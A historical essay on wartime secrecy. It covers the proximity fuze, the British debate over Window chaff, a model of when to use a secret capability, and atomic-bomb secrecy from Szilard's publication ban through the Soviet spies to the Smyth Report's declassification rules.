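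The Combined Chiefs began to relax their restrictions on the fuze in the summer of 1944, when Germany started launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a pilotless jet aircraft that flew straight and level, which made it an ideal target for the fuze. The British moved large numbers of guns to the Channel coast, where they could fire over water. In the first week of the attacks the defenders destroyed 24 percent of the bombs they engaged, and in the last month 79 percent. On the last day of large-scale attacks only 4 of 104 bombs got through. The fuze was only partly responsible, because the guns also had new radar and aiming computers, and fighters and barrage balloons brought down some of the bombs. But Howeth reports that the guns' success rose in step with the share of proximity-fuzed shells they fired.

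Germany then turned the V-1 on Antwerp, the port that supplied the Allied armies. Defending the port meant firing shells with the fuze over land close to the front. The Combined Chiefs approved the fuze's use against land targets in October and dropped the remaining restrictions as the defense of Antwerp went on. Artillery crews first used the fuze widely in December, against the German offensive in the Ardennes (the Battle of the Bulge). An ordinary shell buries much of its blast in the earth, so a soldier in a foxhole has a fair chance of surviving it, but the fuze made shells burst overhead and throw fragments down into the foxhole.

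The evidence for the fuze's effect on land is weaker than the evidence for its effect at sea and against flying bombs. Howeth calls the effect on land devastating but gives no numbers, and General George Patton gave none when he said that "the funny fuze won the Battle of the Bulge." The German army had already lost momentum for other reasons, including a shortage of fuel and the return of Allied aircraft when the weather cleared.

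The Germans collected fragments of the shells in the Ardennes, but according to *Invention & Technology* they couldn't piece them together before the war ended less than five months later. Tuve's group had needed two years to go from its first experiments to the *Cleveland* trial. Copying would have been quicker than inventing, but Germany had too little time left to design a copy, build the factories and supply its guns. The risk that had justified the ban in 1943 was mostly gone by the end of 1944.

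The ban did not protect the fuze from insiders. By the end of 1944, 87 contractors were making parts, and factories were producing 40,000 fuzes a day. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer whom the United States later executed as an atomic spy, worked as an army inspector at one of the companies involved. That December he gave a complete fuze to his Soviet contact. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had a working example while the Germans were recovering only fragments.

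### Window, a secret both sides had

Radar sends out radio pulses and listens for echoes. A strip of metal foil half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects the pulse strongly for its size, so a bundle of strips drifting down from an aircraft looks like another bomber on the screen. If enough bombers drop enough bundles, the operator can no longer pick out a real bomber. The British code-named the strips Window.

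The Chiefs of Staff approved Window for raids on Germany in April 1942. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would blind night-fighter radar as well as gun-aiming radar. If the Germans copied it, night fighters might be unable to defend British cities. The Chiefs withdrew their approval, and the argument went on for about sixteen months. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), the British official history, follows it from meeting to meeting.

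Security was poor from the start. Window had become common gossip in the Royal Air Force and inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials decided to spread a rumor that the trials had failed. In October 1942 an intelligence report concluded that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Henry Tizard, one of the scientists behind Britain's radar defenses, thought Bomber Command should therefore use Window at once.

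He was right that the Germans had already thought of the device the British were keeping from them. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that they did not pursue it for fear of giving the British a way to defeat German radar.

Meanwhile the balance of bombing had shifted. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943 Britain lost 858 bombers, and Germany lost 27 by British estimates. Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated that Window would have saved about 230 British bombers and 16 German ones if both sides had used it in that period. These estimates were generous because they drew on an Air Staff calculation that assumed radar-guided fighters and guns would hit nothing once Window blinded their radar. But even a tenth of the estimated British saving would have exceeded the whole German one.

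The one good argument for waiting was that Fighter Command could use the time to prepare. Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)* notes that by July 1943 the British expected their new night-fighter radar, which worked on a much shorter wavelength, to cope with German strips. But the British did not use the time to prepare Window itself. When Portal held a conference in April 1943 to recommend using Window, he learned that the factories were making too little of it and cutting it to the wrong size, and that an automatic launcher was eighteen months away. The Chiefs of Staff then postponed its use again until the Allies had landed in Sicily.

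Churchill ended the dispute on 15 July. Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defense, still feared what German bombers could do and wanted to take the question to the War Cabinet. Churchill said that it was too technical for the Cabinet and that he would take responsibility.

### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24 July 1943, Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, with orders to drop a bundle of Window every minute once they neared the German coast. Searchlights swung aimlessly, and British listeners heard confusion among German controllers and pilots. Bomber Command made four major raids on the city in ten days. The second started a firestorm, and together the raids killed tens of thousands of people.

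| Attack | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window | – | – | 6.1% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 777 | 27 | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 740 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Berlin, three raids, 23 August to 3 September | 1,719 | 123 | 7.2% |

In one paper, the Air Staff credited Window, which consisted of strips of foil, with saving 78 aircraft on the first night. The loss rates in the same paper imply a saving of about 36, since the force lost 12 bombers and would have lost about 48 at the old rate.

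The losses rose with each attack because the Germans adapted quickly. Their old system had used radar to guide each fighter to a single bomber. By the second Hamburg raid, controllers were broadcasting a running commentary on where the whole stream of bombers was heading, and the pilots searched for targets by eye. Fighters also gathered over the city under attack, where fires and searchlights made the bombers visible from above. The Germans had first tried this method, called Wild Boar, in early July, before Window appeared. At the end of August they added bright parachute flares. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a radar operator in a crew new to the method, who said that radar had nothing to do with their success over Berlin that night.

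Berlin was farther away than Hamburg and better defended, so the table overstates how much of the advantage vanished. Bomber Command lost 4.7 percent of its aircraft on major raids during the Battle of the Ruhr, from March to July 1943, and 4.1 percent on major raids over Germany from the first Hamburg attack to mid-November. The loss rate fell by about an eighth, but the Air Staff had predicted a third. Webster and Frankland believe the rate would have risen without Window, because the later raids generally went deeper into Germany. If so, Window continued to save bombers for months after the Germans understood it.

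Despite the fear of retaliation, the Germans made hardly any effective use of the strips against England or in the Mediterranean. Webster and Frankland call the sixteen-month delay one of the last achievements of the German bomber force, which had caused it mostly by bluff.

### A model of when to use a secret

Under the rule given earlier, to act only when the gain exceeds the expected loss from exposure, a secret is safe as long as its holder does nothing. But a rival may think of the same thing, as Window shows. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, account for this by adapting the model in Axelrod's 1979 paper on surprise. They were writing about computer attacks, particularly those that exploit a software flaw unknown to the software's makers.

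In their model, the owner of a capability faces new stakes, *s*, each year. It sees how high they are this year and knows how likely each level is in future, but not when high stakes will come. It chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the capability only when *s* is at least *T*. The average gain on those occasions is *G(T)*. Two probabilities describe the capability itself. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner holds it back. Finally, *w* is a discount factor: at 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today. The value of the capability, *V*, is then

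V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first part covers years in which the owner acts, gaining *G(T)* and keeping the capability with probability *S*. The rest covers years in which it waits. Solving for *V* gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9, and the capability has a stealth of 0.5 and a persistence of 0.8. With a threshold of 2, the owner acts five years in six and gains 4 on average when it does, so the numerator is 3.33. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.225, or 0.505, and *V* is about 6.6. The table compares this with the other thresholds, and with a capability that is almost certain to be lost if the owner uses it and almost certain to last if not.

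| Act when stakes are at least | V with S = 0.5, P = 0.8 | V with S = 0.1, P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 6.60 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 4.58 |
| 4 | 6.02 | 4.74 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 3.08 | 3.67 |

The best rule is to use the fairly stealthy capability at 2 or more and the fragile one only at 4 or more. Setting the threshold one step off loses little in either case. Saving the capability for a 6 loses a lot, and in both columns it is worse than using it every time.

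The thresholds come from the same comparison as the simple rule. Acting now yields *s* + *wSV* and waiting yields *wPV*, so the owner should act when *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, which is 1.8 for the stealthier capability and 3.6 for the fragile one. High persistence therefore favors waiting, and high stealth favors early use. Axelrod and Iliev add that waiting is more worthwhile when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, and that with constant stakes the owner should start at once and continue for as long as the capability works.

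Their example of acting too soon is China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. At the time, China accounted for 97 percent of world exports of these metals, which electronics makers need. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others began investing in mines elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat as effectively again.

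### Where the two weapons break the model

The model assigns each capability a single value for stealth, but the fuze had at least two, close to 1 over the ocean and much lower over land. The sensible policy was therefore a low threshold for use at sea and a high one over land, and the Combined Chiefs adopted roughly that. The V-1 attacks and the threat to Antwerp then raised the stakes. The approaching end of the war lowered the threshold, because fewer battles remained to save the fuze for. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that the future goes on indefinitely.

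The assumption that the stakes vary at random from one occasion to the next does not fit Window. Bombers flew against German radar night after night, and each raid without Window led to aircraft losses. The stakes were therefore nearly constant, and when stakes are constant, waiting has no point.

The model's largest gap is that it represents only the weapon's owner. When the owner loses its capability, the value drops to zero and nothing else happens, whereas the British and Americans feared facing their own weapons. Axelrod and Iliev leave this interaction to future research, but a small change to the model can represent it. Let *X* be the value of the owner's position once both sides have the weapon. The owner should then act when *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)(*V* − *X*), with *V* recalculated to include *X*. The original model sets *X* at zero.

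For the fuze over Europe in 1943, *X* was probably negative because German guns would have had far more aircraft to shoot at than Allied guns, and that raised the threshold for using it. For Window in the same year, *X* was positive because Britain had many more bombers to protect than Germany did, and could expect a net advantage even if the Germans copied the strips the next day. Holding back the fuze was sound, but holding back Window was a mistake by 1943 at the latest.

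The model also has a single owner who bears all the gains and losses. In practice, Fighter Command would have had to cope with German Window, while Bomber Command benefited from British Window. At the November 1942 meeting, the head of Fighter Command argued against using Window. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, sent a deputy, who suggested that the bombers were already confusing the German defenses well enough by flying in a dense stream. Tizard was not there, and nobody else pressed the case for the bomber crews.

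## The atomic bomb before Hiroshima: who was kept from knowing, and who found out

The Allies already had working fuzes and foil when they began to argue about holding them back, but physicists began to argue about secrecy six years before there was an atomic bomb, and none of them had authority over the others.

The bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would support one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Senior British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected that he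 wanted money from the patent.

### Szilard's publication ban

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium, a process called fission. Szilard, who had moved to New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject at once. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his campaign from letters and interviews. Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

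On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong research group in Paris. The letter was tentative. Szilard called it a precaution, to explain a cable he might send some weeks later. Two days afterward Fermi also wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to accept a majority decision, and the group asked its journal to delay their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them yet. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr,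 the Danish physicist, went along although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

The French refused to withhold publication. They first replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news agency had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard explained that the report concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot cabled back that he would publish.

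Joliot had better reasons than the news report. He believed in open science, and like Fermi and Bohr he thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would honor a pact that, as far as he could tell, two refugees were promoting. If others broke it, his group would lose the credit, and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Later in April he wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to do the work. Szilard believed that holdouts would eventually join, because a group that published would reveal its results without seeing anyone else's. But that group would also get the credit, which mattered more to most physicists.

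Columbia then published too. On 22 April the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany wrote to their government, German officials held a secret meeting on fission within days, and a British physicist decided to warn London. Joliot's agreement to withhold his results would probably have delayed all this only a little. Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that once Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer knew about fission, they all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of each other.

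Szilard had more success in 1940, when he was protecting specific results. British, French and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but the Americans had not. The US government's uranium committee took no action on secrecy, and an admiral who attended as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor, a device that sustains a controlled chain reaction, and pressed others to do the same. Without any government involvement, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors in June to send him all fission papers before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones to a few people and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates.

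Weart and Ord between them show what happened to four important results of that year.

| Result, 1940 | What its finders did | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it can slow them in a reactor (Columbia) | Withheld it | German physicists measured carbon wrongly and relied on scarce heavy water instead |
| A reactor could make a new element, plutonium, suitable for a bomb (Princeton) | Withheld it | The Germans had the idea by July; the Soviets learned of it from spies in 1943 |
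| Uranium hit by neutrons turns into neptunium, the step before plutonium (Berkeley) | Published it | The Soviets noticed the paper only in 1943 |
| Graphite, a form of carbon, slows neutrons well (Soviet Union) | Published it | Physicists in other countries seem to have missed it |

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. One reason for doubt is that the Germans could have read a correct Soviet figure in a leading American journal and apparently did not (last row of the table).

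### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. By 1942 he was training as an air force engineer. When he searched foreign journals for new work on fission, he found that scientists in Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on the subject for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that they were working on a bomb.

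Flerov first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. He got no reply, so in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had the weapon "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of dropping the work in the Soviet Union. The profile *Georgy Flerov*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, leaves open whether Stalin ever saw the letter. According to a review of the historian David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the letter probably made no difference by itself, because Soviet spies had already reported the British project.

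Ord isn't sure that the Americans could have avoided this side effect of their secrecy. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, but that didn't hide the gap. A convincing cover story would have needed well-known physicists to keep publishing plausible, unimportant work on fission.

The Soviets had also learned a good deal before the silence began. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, worked out that a bomb needed kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, rather than tons of ordinary uranium. They told the British government in a secret memorandum, but Peierls had already published the method of calculation, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used his paper to reach a figure of about ten kilograms in 1941, according to *David Holloway's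 Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

### Compartments

In 1942 the US Army took over the American work, which became known as the Manhattan Project, and put General Leslie Groves in charge. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and around half a million worked on it at some point. No organization could screen so many people well enough to trust them all with the secret, so Groves wanted each of them to know only what their job required. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women sat at control panels and kept needles within a set range without knowing that the machines were separating uranium.

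Keeping workers ignorant could be dangerous. Those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction, and they were storing it in ways that might have caused one. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, sent the physicist Richard Feynman, who insisted on telling the plant's engineers what they were handling.

Groves and his superiors also kept the project from nearly all of Congress. They paid for it out of general army funds until 1944, when they told a few congressional leaders, who helped pass the funding without debate. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, agreed in 1943 not to investigate the project's plants. He learned what they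 were for when he became president in April 1945. Stalin had by then known about the project for years.

Los Alamos was the main exception to compartmentalization. Oppenheimer, its director, had the scientists discuss their problems freely across groups because the parts of the design depended on one another. This probably sped up work on the bomb, but it also let a spy at Los Alamos learn far more than one at Oak Ridge could. Security officers at Los Alamos read letters and listened to telephone calls but did not catch a single spy (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015).

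### What the spies delivered

In July 1941 a British government committee, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The British sent the report to Washington, where the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, discovered this when he flew over to ask why nobody had answered. In October the report also reached Moscow, almost certainly from John Cairncross, who later gave the Soviets Ultra decrypts.

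The Soviets also made little use of their intelligence about the bomb. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the information from Cairncross and his fellow spies was too good to be true. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a small project, led by Kurchatov, which had about twenty scientists the next year. The Soviet Union had learned of the secret work on a bomb before the Manhattan Project began, but this knowledge did not lead to a serious Soviet effort during the war.

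The most important spies were two physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain and came to America with the British team. In his 1950 confession, he said he kept friendship and spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called "controlled schizophrenia." Theodore Hall was nineteen when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to notes from Soviet intelligence files, he wanted to spare the Soviet Union from blackmail at a peace conference. Wellerstein suspects that ego also played a part.

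Fuchs told the Soviets about a problem they could not have found for themselves, because they had no plutonium to test. Some of the atoms in reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously. In a bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another, these atoms would start the reaction too early and the bomb would fizzle. The Americans solved the problem with implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it inward very fast. In June 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the implosion bomb. Hall independently supplied the design, which reassured the Soviets that it was not a trick. Together, the spies provided about 10,000 pages of technical material. Historians were still identifying spies more than seventy years later. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes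 described the role of Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, in the CIA's in-house journal.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his own scientists where the information came from. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and he gained a reputation for brilliant intuition.

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Estimates of how much time the spies had saved differ, partly because they start from different expectations of when the bomb would be ready. According to the historian Vince Houghton, American officials had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date, whereas Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb for 1947.

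A 1994 article from the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviets about two years. Holloway thinks they would have built the bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly, and gives no figure. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that spies, not Soviet physicists, produced the bomb. Khariton ran the Soviet weapons laboratory and so had a personal stake in the question. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can estimate the time saved, because the Soviets repeated all the work to check the intelligence and because most of the labor in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium.

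A rough check supports the estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union something like one to two years on the bomb's design. The country had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so it could not have built the simpler uranium bomb before then. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would have discovered that plutonium did not work in that simpler design only after their first production reactor started in June 1948. They would then have had to invent implosion, which took the Americans about a year of intense work. This estimate assumes that uranium enrichment would have gone just as fast without the spies' reports on it. The supply of raw uranium also affected the pace of the work. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany in 1945 had saved him a year on his first reactor.

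### The race with Germany

Szilard and many of the other refugees had pressed for a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, later said that the Nazi government had also taken nuclear physics seriously because it worried about an American bomb, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

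In 1942 Germany decided against a full bomb program. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Reactor research continued, with perhaps a thousand people involved in total.

The writer Thomas Powers argues that Heisenberg knew how to build a bomb and hid it. Peierls, who had once been Heisenberg's assistant, said that he was bad at arithmetic. Holloway describes a middle position, in which Heisenberg wasn't eager to build a bomb and never tried to work out what it required. The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held German physicists in 1945 and recorded them with hidden microphones. Heisenberg at first did not believe the news of Hiroshima, and when he did, he was confused about how much uranium a bomb needed, which is hard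 to reconcile with Powers's version.

Until 1944, the Allies believed that Germany was well ahead in developing an atomic bomb. Ord finds it surprising that they spied so little on the German program, given how hard they worked to sabotage the Norwegian plant that supplied its heavy water. This was partly due to their own secrecy, because an agent who asked about uranium would reveal the Allies' interest in it, and a well-informed agent might talk if captured. Groves sent a mission called Alsos into Europe to investigate, with Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific leader. Goudsmit was a good physicist, and he was useful partly because he knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. Late in 1944, his team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans did not even have a working reactor.

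Flerov had made a related mistake when he inferred from the silence in the journals that both the Americans and the Germans were building a bomb. The Germans were keeping a much smaller effort secret. An outsider could infer from the silence that a government cared about fission, but not how far its work had got.

The discovery did not slow the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined it only because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944.

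### Whether to tell Stalin

By then Bohr was arguing that America and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they finished it. He wanted to disclose the project's existence but not its technical details. He reasoned that the Soviets could eventually build their own bomb, and that if they learned of the American one only when it was ready, they would take the secrecy as a sign of hostility. If they heard early, the common danger might persuade both sides to accept international control.

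Bohr put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. Churchill was impatient with him and thought that he and Roosevelt could settle any postwar problem between themselves. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic. But in September the two leaders signed a memorandum rejecting the idea and ordering inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued that the basic facts were common knowledge and that Soviet scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years. After the first use of the bomb, they wrote, other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The scientists also warned that a surprise attack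 on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent one. They recommended either demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations on a desert or barren island, or keeping it secret for as long as possible.

The second option would have kept secret that an atomic bomb could be built and given the United States time to build up its own stock of bombs. Neither Bohr nor the Franck group knew that Stalin already had spies' reports on the project.

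Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up the Interim Committee to advise Truman on the bomb. At its meeting on 31 May, Oppenheimer suggested discussing the bomb with the Russians in general terms, and General Marshall wondered about inviting two Soviet scientists to the first test. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, objected that Stalin would then ask to become a partner. He thought the bomb would give America political leverage over the Soviet Union, and the committee at first sided with him. It also rejected a demonstration of the bomb because its scientific advisers could not think of one likely to end the war.

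On 21 June the committee changed its mind and recommended that Truman tell Stalin at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. If Stalin asked for details, Truman should say he was not ready to give any.

On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first test, Truman walked over to Stalin at the end of a session at Potsdam and mentioned that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without saying that it was atomic. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter recalled only a nod. Soviet agents had already reported that a plutonium bomb was about to be tested, though they expected a yield of only five kilotons, about a quarter of the real one. Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam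 later wrote that Stalin had talked of speeding up the Soviet bomb project.

Years of secret reports had persuaded Stalin to fund a laboratory, but he did not make the bomb his top priority until after Hiroshima. The city's destruction persuaded him to build an industry, and on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he signed the decree that set up a crash program. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people, including uranium miners in Eastern Europe.

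Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr but ended unconvinced, because he thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him. He still believes Truman should have followed the committee's advice, which might have eased some of the suspicion, although Stalin could equally have taken it as a threat. From Hiroshima until negotiations opened at the United Nations in June 1946, the American and Soviet governments discussed little about the bomb except how to set up a commission to talk about it.

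## The Smyth Report: what to publish once the bomb was known

At Potsdam on 24 July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that America had a powerful new weapon. On 12 August, his government published a history of how it had made the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department, had written it while working part-time for the Manhattan Project. He meant to call it *Atomic Bombs*, but those words were too secret to print in advance, so officials planned to add them with a rubber stamp just before release. In the rush hardly anyone used the stamp, so the book went out under its long subtitle, and readers called it the Smyth Report.

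The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that the atomic bomb existed, but the project's leaders still had to decide how much information about it to keep secret. They had begun considering this in 1944, more than a year before the bombing.

### Two reasons to publish

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science from Washington, thought citizens would have to decide what to do about the bomb and could not decide well in ignorance. In a September 1944 letter to Stimson, partly reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, they asked for a rather detailed history that would give the essential scientific facts and credit the scientists responsible. Smyth also argued in his preface that citizens needed to be informed to make these decisions. He did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for the country's engineers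 and scientists, who could explain it to everyone else.

General Groves worried that, without guidance, workers leaving the project after the war would each decide differently what they could tell reporters and prospective employers. He wrote in his foreword, reprinted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report*, that the book contained everything he could release, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

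Wellerstein (2017) writes in *The Smyth Report* that Groves had tried and failed earlier in the war to stop local newspapers from printing anything about Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. Groves learned that reporters dug up a good deal when told nothing but were usually content with a little information. He also pressed Smyth to name more people. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* that Groves feared scientists and contractors would give away secrets while claiming credit the book had denied them.

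In 1962, Smyth wrote in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that both those who wanted to release the most information and those who wanted to release the least had asked for an extensive official account.

Britain was a partner in the project, so the Americans needed its consent. On 2 August Stimson held a two-hour meeting with Groves, Conant, Tolman (Groves's scientific adviser) and James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British team in America. Groves and Conant tried to reassure Stimson that publication would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. Chadwick had not read the manuscript and could not see why anyone would want to publish it. When he read it, he was alarmed. After another talk with Groves and Conant he changed his mind, and wrote that a report of this kind might well be "necessary to maintain security of the really essential facts of the project."

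On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered the report's release. Bush remembered him staring at the ceiling and saying that he regretted having to make such decisions before he gave the order. The army had already printed a thousand copies at the Pentagon and locked them in Groves's office.

### The release rules

In the spring of 1945, Smyth and Richard Tolman agreed on written criteria, which were the first declassification rules for nuclear weapons. Information had to pass the first test below and either of the other two.

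- It was important for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.
- Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge "combined with the knowledge that the project was in the overall successful."
- It had no real bearing on the production of bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The rule set the size of the group at fifteen, with no more than five senior people.

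The deduction rule assumed that everyone would know the bomb worked by the time they read the report, so Tolman's censors had to ask what a good physicist would conclude from that. For instance, physicists knew of no practical route to a bomb except separating uranium-235 in quantity or making plutonium in reactors, so they could infer that the Americans had done one or the other, and hiding this would have protected very little.

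The rule is hard to apply, though, because the censors already knew the answers, and a solution looks obvious to someone who has seen it. As late as 31 July the drafters were still tightening the wording. Wellerstein found that they replaced "can be deduced" with "will surely be deduced."

The college laboratory rule limited the work a single disclosure could save a rival to what fifteen people could do in a year. That was a small effort by American standards, but Kurchatov's laboratory did not have many more people in 1943. The rule also considered each item alone, and a book containing dozens of them could save a rival much more work than the limit allowed for one.

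### What the censors cut

These rules allowed basic physics and excluded most of the rest. Groves thought the average scientist could not get the materials needed to repeat the project's metallurgy, so metallurgy was cut, along with much of the chemistry. The censors also removed the work on bomb design. Oppenheimer sent Smyth a careful list of corrections to the chapter on Los Alamos, including a history of implosion, but almost everything he had corrected was cut before publication. The report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

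The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues in her 2008 Princeton doctoral dissertation that the Smyth Report made the bomb look like an achievement of physics, and that later histories copied this picture. The explicitly physics divisions had only about 20 percent of the staff at Los Alamos in August 1944, while chemistry had 22 percent and engineering and ordnance 28 percent. For years Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists.

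Press Schwartz attributes the bias to the security rules and to Smyth's own sense of what counted as interesting science. Wellerstein agrees but thinks other readers of her work have underrated the second cause, since physicists also dominated the project's leadership and edited the book. He rejects the historian Jimena Canales's later theory that officials played down chemistry to keep the public from associating the bomb with poison gas. He has found no document connecting the two, and officials began to worry about the comparison only after Hiroshima.

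The bias also misled readers about what a rival would need. Wellerstein's example is the chapter on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, which the lighter uranium-235 passes slightly more easily. The chapter explains the principle and the basic calculations, and looks detailed to an untrained reader, but it does not explain how to make the barriers, a process that the United States still largely keeps secret. It only hints that the gas corrodes the plant, and leaves out the engineers' remedy of coating everything in nickel. Smyth also did not describe the chemistry of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, which stayed classified until the 1960s.

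None of these was "the secret of the bomb," because a country that wanted one needed many such practical answers, and had to steal them or find them by trial and error. A reader who had learned about the bomb from a book on nuclear physics could easily imagine that America was guarding a formula.

### What German physicists worked out from the news

By chance, the British were running something close to a test of the deduction rule at Farm Hall, where they were recording ten German scientists. Most of the ten had worked on uranium during the war, and none knew about the Manhattan Project. On 6 August, six days before the Smyth Report came out, the officer in charge told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb.

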